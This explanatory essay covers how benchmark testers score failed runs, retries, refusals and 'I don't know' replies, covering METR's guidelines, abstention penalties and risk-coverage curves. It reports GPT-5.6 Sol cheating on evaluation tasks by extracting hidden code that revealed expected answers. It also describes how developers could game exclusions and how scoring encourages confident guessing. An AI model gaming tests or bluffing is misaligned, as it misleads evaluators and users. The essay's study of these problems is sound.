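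The analogy is also weaker than it looks. A pupil misses the last questions because they come last, and they may be no harder than the others. A language model usually receives each question as a separate request, so when it runs out of time, it does so while working on that very question. This makes it more likely that the missing questions are hard for it. (Whether a tester should count a truncated answer as wrong depends on other things too, such as who set the limit.)

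### When a statistical method fails to run

Statisticians face the same choice when they compare methods of data analysis on many data sets, real or simulated, and some methods crash, take too long or fail to converge on an answer. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, reviewed 482 studies based on simulated data. Only 23 percent mentioned such failures, and 14 percent reported how they had handled them. The reviewers could identify the approach in 81 studies. The most common one, used in 35, was to drop the failed result only for the method that failed, as a benchmark does when it leaves out one model's non-answers.

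Pawel and colleagues warn that this can make a method look better than it is if it fails on the most difficult data sets. Another nine studies dropped the data set for every method, which makes the comparison fairer but limits it to data sets that all the methods could handle.

They also give an example of the harm poor handling can do. A 1996 simulation study supported the rule that logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, needs at least ten events, such as deaths, for each variable. Other publications have cited the study more than 8,000 times. Later researchers showed that its findings depended on how it treated data sets on which the calculation had failed because the variables predicted the outcome perfectly. Such data sets are more common when there are few events per variable, the condition the study was examining.

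In ordinary research, statisticians often fill gaps in their data with estimates. *Missing Values in Empirical Research* (2026) recommends multiple imputation in most cases, which fills each gap several times with plausible values so that the final result reflects the uncertainty. This makes sense for a patient's unrecorded blood pressure, because a true value existed. In *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies*, Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that when a method fails, there is often no hidden result to estimate. They consider both imputation and discarding data inappropriate in most comparison studies, and prefer to call such results "undefined" rather than missing.

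Both kinds of gap occur in language model evaluations. If a server drops a request, the tester can try to estimate or obtain the answer the model would have given. If the model's complete reply is "I don't know", that reply is the result, and treating it as missing data discards something the tester observed.

Statisticians have not agreed on a substitute value for failures either. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) describes several: the worst possible score, the average of the method's other scores, the score of a random prediction, and a penalty that grows with the share of failures. Using the worst score is the same as counting non-answers as wrong, and using the average gives the same result as leaving non-answers out. The score of a random prediction is equivalent to the quarter-point credit in the Bazi table. It suits a multiple-choice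 test, but on a test with open answers it would be close to zero.

Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting how often each method failed under each condition, even if the number is zero, since readers otherwise cannot tell whether nothing failed or nobody checked. They also advise researchers to handle failures in a way that fits the study's purpose. Wünsch and colleagues go further and propose testing each method together with a realistic backup, because an analyst whose method crashes will try something else. Similarly, someone who gets a blank reply from a language model will usually send the question again.

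## The case for retrying or fixing failed runs

Counting a dropped request as wrong and leaving it out both require an assumption about the missing answer. A rerun uses some more tokens, but it can often get the actual answer. So if a failure is easy to fix and has nothing to do with the model's ability, it makes sense to fix it and run the question again.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a comparison of ways to spend extra computation on mathematics problems, shows what rerunning failed requests can fix. The researchers' server limited each request to 4,096 tokens. One method puts eight candidate solutions into a single prompt and asks the model to pick the best, which exceeds the limit when the solutions are long. As a result, 151 requests failed. Harder problems have longer solutions, so the questions that remained after these failures were mostly easy. With a small Qwen model, ordinary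 step-by-step reasoning got 67.9 percent right on the 78 remaining questions and 47.3 percent on the full 150.

Leaving out the failed requests would have scored the pick-the-best method on easier problems than the other methods. Counting them as wrong would have penalized it for a token limit the researchers had set. The researchers instead raised the limit to 16,384 tokens and ran the missing questions until every method had results for all 150. The rerun also changed a conclusion about another method, in which the model criticizes and redoes its work. That method's deficit against the baseline shrank from 11 points to 9 but became statistically significant because the full set was larger.

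### METR's three kinds of failure

The hard part is deciding which failures have nothing to do with ability. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could do dangerous things on their own, published guidelines on this for tests of agents. Under the guidelines, the tester first works on practice tasks and fixes whatever goes wrong, then runs the tasks that count. METR sorts the failures into three kinds.

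| Kind of failure | Mark | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to ability; one fix works for nearly all tasks | A slip in a simple format, an ethical refusal, a wrongly set token or time limit, a crash | Fix and rerun, patch and continue from that point, or count as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, trouble using information from earlier in the task | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let any remaining failure stand |
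| Tradeoff | An easy fix for one task may cause trouble on others | Checking every step so carefully that the token budget runs out, a browsing tool that misreads certain websites | Treat as spurious, or work on it in practice and let what remains stand |

Truncation can fall under any of these headings. If the tester entered the wrong limit, the failure is spurious. If the model spent its budget on careful checking, the failure is a tradeoff, because prompting it to hurry might help on this task and hurt on the next. If the model misjudges how many tokens an approach will take, and errs in both directions, it has a real limitation. If it always errs in the same direction, METR would call the failure spurious, since a general correction could remove it. METR counts a bad habit as spurious if it recurs, mostly in one direction, and an attentive person without special knowledge of the task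 could spot and correct it.

The three treatments for a spurious failure do not all give the same score. Suppose an agent solves 45 of 90 tasks, and its runs on ten more crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. Rerunning the ten would bring its score to about 50 of 100 if it did as well on them as on the rest. Counting them as successes gives 55, which is the best-case bound from the previous section.

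METR described the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural groups. METR's *Resources* adds that finding and correcting failures during the final test may take a lot of labour, and that misclassifying a failure can make the estimate too high or too low.

METR does not seem to have revised the categories since, and it still labels the collection version 0.1. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still refers people who test agents to the protocol that METR wrote the guidelines for. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

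METR's practice has become more settled, though. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff adjust the agent software on practice tasks to deal with spurious failures, then run each test task six times. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, check whether the model had enough tokens, and have several people review any run whose score they may change. METR (2026) also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to exploit or the scoring had errors. Fixing a faulty task once for all models leaves fewer failures to judge run by run.

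### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

Contrary to the strict rule, METR is willing to count a failed run as a success because its scores inform safety decisions. In METR's example protocol, a developer uses the score to decide whether it is acceptably safe to keep a model's weights, use the model internally, release it or build a stronger one. If the score understates what the model can do, the developer takes too few precautions.

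Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can do 45 of 100 hazardous tasks. A model completes 35, fails 40 and refuses 25. The strict rule counts the refusals as failures, so the model scores 35 and the developer adds no safeguards. But the refusals are little evidence of whether the model could have done those tasks. It might be able to do anywhere from 35 to 60, so treating refusals as inability makes it look safer than the evidence supports.

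METR wants the score to cover cases in which a model's safeguards no longer work, for instance because someone has stolen the model and modified it. A model may be safer while it keeps refusing, but for this purpose a refusal is evidence about the safeguards, not about the model's underlying ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly recommends that testers record whether a model's safeguards were on and justify that choice by the aim of the test.

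Overestimates can also do harm by leading to restrictions on a harmless model. METR accepts this because it intended its protocol as an early warning. When a score reaches a worrying level, the right response will often be to pause and build a better test rather than take expensive measures at once. This argument is good as long as a pause causes little disruption. It would be weaker if crossing the threshold automatically kept a product off the market.

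The argument doesn't apply to tests of usefulness. A company choosing a model for its help desk needs to know how often the model refuses ordinary requests, and a tester who counted those refusals as successes would hide that rate.

### What a score after retries measures

Retrying also changes what the score means, which a little algebra makes clear. On each question, let *p* be the chance that one attempt gives a right answer and *q* the chance that it gives a non-answer. The chance of a wrong answer is then 1 − *p* − *q*. Over many runs, the scores approach these values:

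- counting non-answers as wrong: the mean of *p*
- leaving non-answers out: (sum of *p*) / (sum of 1 − *q*)
- retrying until there is an answer: the mean of *p* / (1 − *q*)

To derive the last of these, let *r* be the chance of ending with a right answer. The model can get the question right at once, with probability *p*, or return a non-answer, with probability *q*, and start again. So *r* = *p* + *qr*, which gives *r* = *p* / (1 − *q*) if *q* is less than 1.

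Suppose a test has one easy question, with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0, and one hard question, with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count non-answers as wrong | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Leave non-answers out | (0.9 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) | 0.83 |
| Retry until there is an answer | (0.9 + 0.1/0.2) / 2 | 0.70 |

When the model answers the hard question, it is right half the time. Exclusion and retrying both use that 0.5 but weight it differently. Exclusion gives the hard question a fifth of the weight of the easy one, because only one in five attempts at it produces an answer. Retrying gives both questions equal weight, so it removes the bias from an easier mix of questions.

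Retrying still assumes that the attempts that produced nothing would have been right as often as the other attempts at the same question. This is true if a server dropped 80 percent of the requests at random, and 0.70 is then the score the model would have had on a working server. If the model returned nothing because it was stuck, its chance of solving the hard question in a single attempt is only one in ten, and 0.50 is the right score for one attempt. Retrying gives the model five attempts on average, since 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

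A second model might also have a 0.1 chance of solving the hard question but give a wrong answer whenever it fails. Retrying leaves its score on that question at 0.1, while the model that sometimes returns blanks gets 0.5. This may be fair to a user who would resend a request that came back blank anyway, but that user would pay for five attempts on average, and the score alone does not show that cost.

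The limit on retries also affects the score. If the tester allows *k* retries and counts any remaining failures as wrong, the chance of a right answer is *p*(1 − *q*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *q*). With one retry the two-question score is 0.54, and with five it is 0.63. A tester who writes only that failed questions were "retried" omits a number that can change the score by several points.

### Server errors and bad outputs

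The algebra supports the distinction many testers already make between retrying after a server error, which gives the model the attempt it never had, and retrying after a bad output, which gives it another attempt.

Artificial Analysis keeps to the first kind. It scores models on their first attempt, and its allowance of up to 30 tries applies to API failures. Staff review every question that fails all 30, and the company does not publish results that persistent failures have affected. If every available provider of a proprietary model blocks a question, the model's score may suffer, though the company considers the effect immaterial. (Sending a blocked question to a fallback model would be a different remedy, since the score would then describe two models.)

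UK AISI's Inspect similarly lets testers retry exceptions, such as a lost connection or a crashed container, but normally scores a malformed answer or a refusal immediately. A retry can rerun the whole question, including the model's reply, so if the grader's server fails after the model has answered, the model may answer again. That adds noise but no bias, as long as the failure was unrelated to the first answer.

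Even a true server fault can depend on the reply, because a long reply gives the connection more time to break. DeepSeek's developers warned that regenerating interrupted requests from scratch favours short outputs, and Grabowski followed this up in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*. Grabowski had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100,000 literary pieces, each in a randomly chosen form, then simulated random interruptions that hit about 10 percent of the requests. A haiku took 2.4 seconds on average and failed 7 percent of the time, while a novel chapter took 11.5 seconds and failed 31 percent of the time. Retrying until every request succeeded left 22 percent fewer novel chapters and made the average piece 19 percent shorter.

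The same thing can raise a benchmark score. Suppose that on one question, half of a model's replies are short and correct, and the other half are long and wrong. If interruptions stop 10 percent of the short replies and 40 percent of the long ones, retrying until a reply finishes gives a score of 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 percent, instead of 50 percent. Wrong answers tended to be longer in ARC Prize's test of o3 and o4-mini.

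DeepSeek's developers avoid the problem by resuming an interrupted reply where it stopped. *Sample More, Reflect Less* instead used a fixed random seed for each question, so a rerun should reproduce the lost reply rather than draw a new one.

Some testers resample bad outputs. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which measures how well models produce random values from a requested distribution, discards any malformed, empty, refused or out-of-range output and retries up to five times. In one category of tasks, Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry on 68.6 percent of calls, while GPT-5.4 never needed one. The researchers write that retries do not bias their measures of randomness, which is true if the measures are meant to describe only valid outputs. Someone using the small Llama model without retries would get much worse results than those measures suggest, so it helps that the researchers publish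 the retry rates beside them.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, has a tighter rule that allows one identical repeat request after an empty output or one kind of invalid reply. The researchers used it 42 times, 41 of them for Qwen, and any reply that was still unusable counted against coverage. Re-reading a stored reply with a repaired extractor is safer in this respect than either kind of resampling, because it does not give the model another attempt.

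Testers can't always tell which kind of failure they have. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of replies that break a required format, Claude Sonnet 5 once returned an empty reply after using exactly 4,096 output tokens, the limit the researchers had set. This looks like a truncation, but the researchers had not logged the stop reason and classified it as a parsing error. A tester who treats all empty replies as server faults would retry such a run.

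### Who decides what to rerun

Whoever decides which failures to rerun may want a particular result. METR warns researchers not to use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and it treats a score that falls significantly after such changes as evidence of gaming. It focuses on lower scores because a developer facing a test for dangerous abilities may prefer a low score. A developer competing for first place on a leaderboard wants a high score, so in that case a score that rises after reruns is suspicious.

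The guidelines also cover spurious successes, such as a wrong solution that passes because of a bug. In these cases, METR allows the tester to alter and rerun a task only if there is a clear bug in the agent or task software, or if people who try the task again find it significantly easier than before. Without this limit, a developer could explain away its model's most worrying results one at a time.

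Honest reviewers can introduce bias too, because they tend to look for faults among the failures. In November 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. After reading failed runs, METR's staff identified seven problematic tasks. Removing them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure", since nobody had searched the successful runs for faults that helped the model. Removing the same tasks also raised GPT-5's estimate by about 28 percent, so it barely changed the ratio between the two models' estimates.

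How testers handle contested runs can matter far more than that. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on many tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. These runs differ from non-answers, but the tester has similar choices about how to handle them. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, dropping them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Dropping the runs left several informative long tasks with no data.

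The best protection is to write the retry rule before seeing any results and to base it on what the software records, such as an error code, rather than on whether the answer looks wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which testers document and approve their planned experiments before starting work on the model. It also recommends that they adjust prompts and settings on questions kept separate from the final test, and that they document each problem they find and whether they think it warrants a rerun.

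No rule can cover every case, so outsiders need to be able to check the decisions left to judgment. METR proposes that a third party read the transcripts and confirm that every run counted as failed has a written explanation and that the rules allow that kind of failure to stand. For a benchmark with thousands of questions, reporting each model's retry count and first-attempt score would provide much of the same check with less effort.

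Inspect records the errors that led to each retry. UK AISI advises testers to compare results on retried questions with results on the rest, because a bug that only certain inputs trigger gives the model extra chances on those inputs. A difference would not prove that the retries helped, because the retried questions may be easier or harder than the others. Comparing other models' results on the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

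Reruns also have to happen soon, before the provider replaces the model. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a study of agents that make decisions by testing hypotheses, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash used up its 16,384-token budget on between 22 and 29 percent of cases in an August run. The researchers later tried to rerun one of their comparisons with twice the budget, but on September 19 the provider silently redirected requests to a newer model. The switch was visible only in the model name in the replies and the provider's list of models, and the researchers had to exclude the rerun from their analysis.

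## Giving abstention a score of its own

Rerunning a question helps little when a model has answered "I don't know", so the tester still has to decide how to score that reply. The fourth position is to score it below a right answer but above a wrong one.

### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong marking

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for giving abstention its own score. They start from the observation that if right answers earn one point and everything else earns nothing, a test-taker who wants the highest score should always guess.

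Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, and a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. Answering then earns *p* points on average, so abstaining never scores higher on average, and it scores lower whenever *p* is above 0. This is true for any subject and any kind of model. It also holds when it is uncertain how the grader will mark the answer, because every possible grader gives an answer at least as many points as a blank.

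Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. A model that guessed random dates for 1,000 people would get two or three right, so right-or-wrong marking would rank it above a model that abstained every time. The 997 or so wrong dates would not affect its score.

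More knowledge would reduce the problem but not remove it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, points out that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some real questions are unanswerable. A model can still avoid answering those questions falsely by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues think this marking helps explain why models still confidently state plausible falsehoods. Most benchmarks reward guessing, so developers who tune models to do well on them also train the models to present guesses as fact. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would change little, and they want the main benchmarks rescored instead.

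This diagnosis is less certain than the proof, which shows what a model should do to maximise its score but not how hard developers try to raise that score. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer most SimpleQA Verified questions, so at least one developer has released a model that forgoes points by abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* also calls for benchmarks to be rescored, but acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved abstention through training while the benchmarks stayed the same.

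### From penalty to confidence threshold

Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. Answering now earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than zero only if

*p* > *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90. A tester who wants a threshold of *t* should set the penalty *L* to *t* / (1 − *t*), which is 4 for a threshold of 80 percent.

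Small penalties are enough to stop blind guessing. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a penalty of 1/364 for a wrong answer reduces its expected score to zero. Mark deductions in exams are usually meant to discourage this kind of guess. If a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a blind guess earns 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 on average. But a student who can rule out one option has a 1 in 4 chance and still gains by guessing. An article from the United Nations University mentions older versions of the SAT, the American university entrance test, as a precedent for penalising language models. Researchers have suggested larger penalties for these models, often 1 or 2 points and in one case 9.

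The threshold itself is much older than language models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* credits it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Chow considered a machine that sorts patterns into classes and may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. If the machine knows the probability of each class, its cheapest policy is to accept the most probable class when that probability is above a threshold and to reject the pattern otherwise. The threshold depends only on what each outcome costs. For a benchmark, it is

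*t* = (score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) / (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer).

A tester who dislikes negative marks can therefore give wrong answers zero and each abstention *t* points. For a model with *R* right and *W* wrong answers to *N* questions, that score is

*R* + *t*(*N* − *R* − *W*) = *tN* + (1 − *t*)(*R* − *LW*).

Since *tN* and 1 − *t* are the same for every model, the two schemes always rank models in the same order.

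### The same replies under different scores

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* rescored eight models from 2024 on OpenAI's SimpleQA to see how a penalty changes real results. The table shows four of them, plus an imaginary model that never answers. It adds accuracy when answered and the F-score, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, suggested as a summary number. The F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when answered, or 2*R* / (*N* + *R* + *W*).

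| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy when answered | F-score | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% | 44.8 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% | 38.4 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% | 35.0 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 22.8% | 9.1 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
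| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on overall accuracy and on the F-score, but loses on accuracy when answered and on both net scores. Per hundred questions, it gives 9.3 more right answers and 24.7 more wrong ones. The two models therefore tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9.3/24.7, or about 0.38, and GPT-4o leads only if the penalty is smaller. It is as if GPT-4o had answered 34 questions that Claude skipped and got 27 percent of them right, which is also the threshold set by a penalty of 0.38.

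The F-score favours GPT-4o because it can reward guesses that are probably wrong. When a model answers one more question instead of skipping it, with probability *p* of being right, the numerator of the F-score grows by 2*p* on average and the denominator grows by 1. The score therefore rises if *p* is more than half the current F-score, so models with lower scores can gain from less likely guesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F-score of 35, would have gained from any guess with better than a 17.5 percent chance of being right.

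*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* suggests a single-number score without this loophole, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With the paper's example penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90 percent of its attempted questions right, and none of the models tested in the paper did.

The model that never answers beats all eight real models at penalties of 1 and 2. A model's net score is positive only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above *t*, and the best of the eight, o1-preview, was right on only 47 percent of its attempts. At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet also ranks above o1-preview, which answered more than seven times as many questions correctly. Someone who loses twice as much from a false answer as they gain from a true one should not have relied on any of these models for such questions, but the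 ranking makes no sense as a measure of what the models know.

### AA-Omniscience and the two-part score

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) brought the penalty to a public leaderboard. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and uses a penalty of 1, an approach it takes from the SimpleQA paper. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. All but one of the models attempted at least 65 percent of the questions, and the exception attempted 42 percent.

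A model that answers every question and gets half of them right scores zero on this index, as does a model that never answers.

Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, has since replaced many of the questions and still publishes a net score for it. However, the November 2026 version of its overall Intelligence Index counts accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the non-hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10 and 5 percent, instead of using the net score. Readers can thus see how much a model knows and how often it makes things up.

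Splitting the score changes the incentives less than one might expect. Suppose the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct. The model that is right half the time then earns 5 index points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination. The silent model earns none for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination, so the two still tie.

The double weight on accuracy doesn't encourage guessing either. A model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 30 abstentions per hundred questions earns 4 points for accuracy and 2.5 for non-hallucination, a total of 6.5. If it answered ten more questions and got five right, its net score would stay the same, but its index points would fall to about 6.3. It would have to get at least seven of the ten right to raise its index points.

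The main weakness of this index may be that the non-hallucination rate makes up only a twentieth of it. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few tests of hallucination cannot offset many that reward guessing.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

The scores so far use only what a model finally wrote. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes to look instead at how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, with "I don't know" as one of the options. With equal weights on right and wrong answers, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) for a question is

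(probability of the right answer − total probability of the wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

Burns compares two models that both give the right answer a probability of 40 percent. One puts 59 percent on wrong answers and 1 percent on "I don't know", for a score of (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The other puts 21 percent on wrong answers and 39 percent on "I don't know", for a score of (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. A score based only on the probability of the right answer would be the same for both models.

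Burns applied the score to six small open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for a Llama 3.1 8B model on MMLU, where its ordinary accuracy was 0.68.

Burns interprets the negative scores as a sign of a significant tendency to hallucinate. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, even though it is not overconfident in any of them. With ten options it scores −0.8, and with two it scores 0. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, all six models scored between −0.35 and −0.62. On COPA, PIQA and Winogrande, which have two options, nearly all the scores were slightly above zero. Much of the difference between benchmarks may therefore come from the number of options. A model that spreads its probability over the listed answers is not necessarily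 overconfident, though it is reasonable to want an unsure model to put its probability on "I don't know".

The DCS also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model correctly assigns the first a 60 percent chance of being right. If it reports 60 and 40, it scores +0.2 when the first answer is right and −0.2 when the second is, for an average of 0.04. If it puts all its probability on the first answer, it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, a model maximises the DCS by giving all its probability to its best answer when that answer's chance of being right is above the threshold, and to "I don't know" when it is below. The same strategy maximises an ordinary net score with the same weights.

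Burns accepts that the DCS is not a proper scoring rule, which would give the best average score to whoever reports their true probabilities. The DCS is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour rather than accurate probabilities. That aim is defensible, but a net score creates the same incentive without requiring access to a model's probabilities. Unlike a net score, the DCS also describes how models spread their uncertainty when they haven't been trained to maximise the DCS.

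### Risk-coverage curves

Every score so far measures a model at the level of caution it happened to show. GPT-4o attempted 99 percent of SimpleQA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65 percent, so their scores differ partly because GPT-4o was more willing to answer. We cannot tell from their totals whether GPT-4o would have been more accurate than Claude if it had also skipped the 35 percent of questions it was least sure about.

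Selective prediction deals with this by attaching a confidence score to every answer. The tester sets a threshold, keeps the answers above it and discards the rest. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of answers kept, and usually lets in more errors. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk, which is the error rate among the kept answers, against coverage at every threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed the theory in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to neural networks in 2017.

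A language model's confidence score can come from the probability of the words it wrote, how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or the confidence it states when asked directly. The official prompt for HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 very hard questions, includes a request for a confidence score with each answer, so anyone with the replies could draw the curve.

Suppose models C and D each answer five questions. C gets three right, and its two wrong answers are the ones with its lowest confidence. D gets four right, but its one wrong answer is the one with its highest confidence.

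| Answers kept | Coverage | C's error rate | D's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident only | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Two most confident | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Three | 60% | 0% | 33% |
| Four | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| All five | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| **Average** | | **13%** | **46%** |

D is the better choice for someone who needs all five answers, because it makes half as many errors. If two of the five questions can go to a human expert, C is better because it makes no errors on the other three. A single score would not have shown both results.

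The curve also shows how many questions a model should answer under a given penalty. At coverage *c* and risk *r*, a penalty of *L* gives a net score per question of *c* × [1 − (1 + *L*)*r*], and the best point on the curve is where this score is highest. With a penalty of 1, C does best by answering three questions and D by answering all five, and both score three points. D scores higher than C if the penalty is below 1, and C scores higher if it is above 1.

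Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is roughly the average in the bottom row. Lower is better on this measure, and C scores much better than D although D answers more questions correctly. D's one confident error counts in all five rows, while C's least confident error counts only in the last. The area thus combines a model's accuracy with how well its confidence ranks its answers, and gives great weight to its few most confident answers. It also averages over levels of coverage that may not matter to anyone. A help desk that must answer at least 90 percent of its questions doesn't need the error rate at 20 percent. If the curves cross, as they do here, it is better to show them or to give the error rate at the coverage someone needs.

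*The Missing "I Don't Know"* defends the single net score against the curve. It argues that the net score at a stated penalty is a valid way to rank unmodified models, whatever their coverage, because each model's behaviour is already fixed when the test is marked. The area under the curve instead measures how well a model ranks its own confidence. This argument seems right for a buyer who will use the model unchanged, but a developer who plans to add a confidence filter learns more from the curve.

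### Who chooses the penalty

Any particular penalty can fairly be called arbitrary, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a penalty of 0.3 but loses to it at 0.5. Right-or-wrong marking also involves a choice of penalty, because it sets *L* to zero. That suits someone who loses nothing by acting on a false answer, and few people are in that position.

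Testers can largely avoid choosing a single penalty by scoring the same replies at many penalties, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends. Every scheme that ranks a right answer above an abstention, and an abstention at least as high as a wrong answer, corresponds to some threshold between 0 and 1, so a sweep over thresholds covers them all. For two models, the penalty at which they score equally summarises the whole sweep. Reporting that GPT-4o leads below 0.38 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads above it is more useful than reporting either net score, because readers can apply the penalty that suits their own use.

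Users also seldom state a threshold, such as asking for a birthday only if the model is at least 75 percent sure. A model that hasn't been told the penalty for a wrong answer can only use its usual level of caution, so its net score partly measures whether that level happens to suit the penalty the tester chose. Testers can state the penalty in the prompt, but whether models then adjust as they should has to be tested. Errors have consequences whether or not the user mentions them, and these differ between creative writing, medical questions and legal advice, which is a reason to choose the penalty separately for each kind of test.

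Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites a re-check of MMLU that found errors in about 6.5 percent of its questions. If each of those errors caused the key to reject the right answer, a perfect model would score 93.5 without a penalty, 87 with a penalty of 1 and 35 with a penalty of 9. A high penalty is safe only if someone has carefully checked the test's answers.

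Rewarding abstention can also disadvantage particular groups of users. A model that is weak in Swahili gets a better net score by declining medical questions in that language, which may be the right choice. But Swahili speakers then get fewer answers, and the overall score doesn't show this. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* suggests reporting each group's abstention rate and accuracy on answered questions, using questions of similar difficulty across groups. This would show whether a model declines more often for one group because it is weak in that group's language or without such a reason.

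### Hedged answers and unearned credit

Three categories do not cover everything a model may write. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff about a birthday, such as "September 30", with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn". If the birthday is in autumn, the vague reply is true and tells the user more than "I don't know". SimpleQA's original definition counts it as not attempted, because it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it.

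Other graders define abstention differently. In *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its parameters, the SimpleQA grading prompt counts an incomplete answer as incorrect and a very vague one as not attempted. If a question asks for a day and a year and the model gives only the correct year, the reply is an abstention under the original definition but could be an error under the *Cortex* prompt. With a penalty of 9 for errors, that difference changes the score for the question by nine points.

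Graders can apply a given definition consistently, at least to short answers. OpenAI's researchers read 300 graded SimpleQA replies, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on only two. Choosing the definition is harder. Artificial Analysis added a fourth grade for partial answers in AA-Omniscience, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* limits its proposal to questions with discrete answers because it has no good way to score a long reply that only partly commits to an answer.

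Replies that are not abstentions can earn the same credit as abstentions, as model A's truncations did in the invented test of 100 questions. A grader model that sees only the text may well label an empty or truncated reply "not attempted", since it contains no false claim. If 20 of a model's 100 replies are wrong and a shorter token budget cuts off all 20, its net score rises by 20 points at a penalty of 1. The *Cortex* prompt also puts refusals in the same category as admissions of ignorance, so a model could gain from an overactive safety filter.

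The remedy is to sort replies by stop reason before grading, and to give abstention credit only when the model chose to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* defines abstention this way and leaves safety refusals to safety benchmarks. Truncations still need a score. Subtracting the penalty treats a truncation like a false statement, although it misled nobody, while a zero gives it the same credit as an honest admission of not knowing. The zero is easier to defend if the product also cuts off long replies, because its users then get no answer where they might have got a wrong one.

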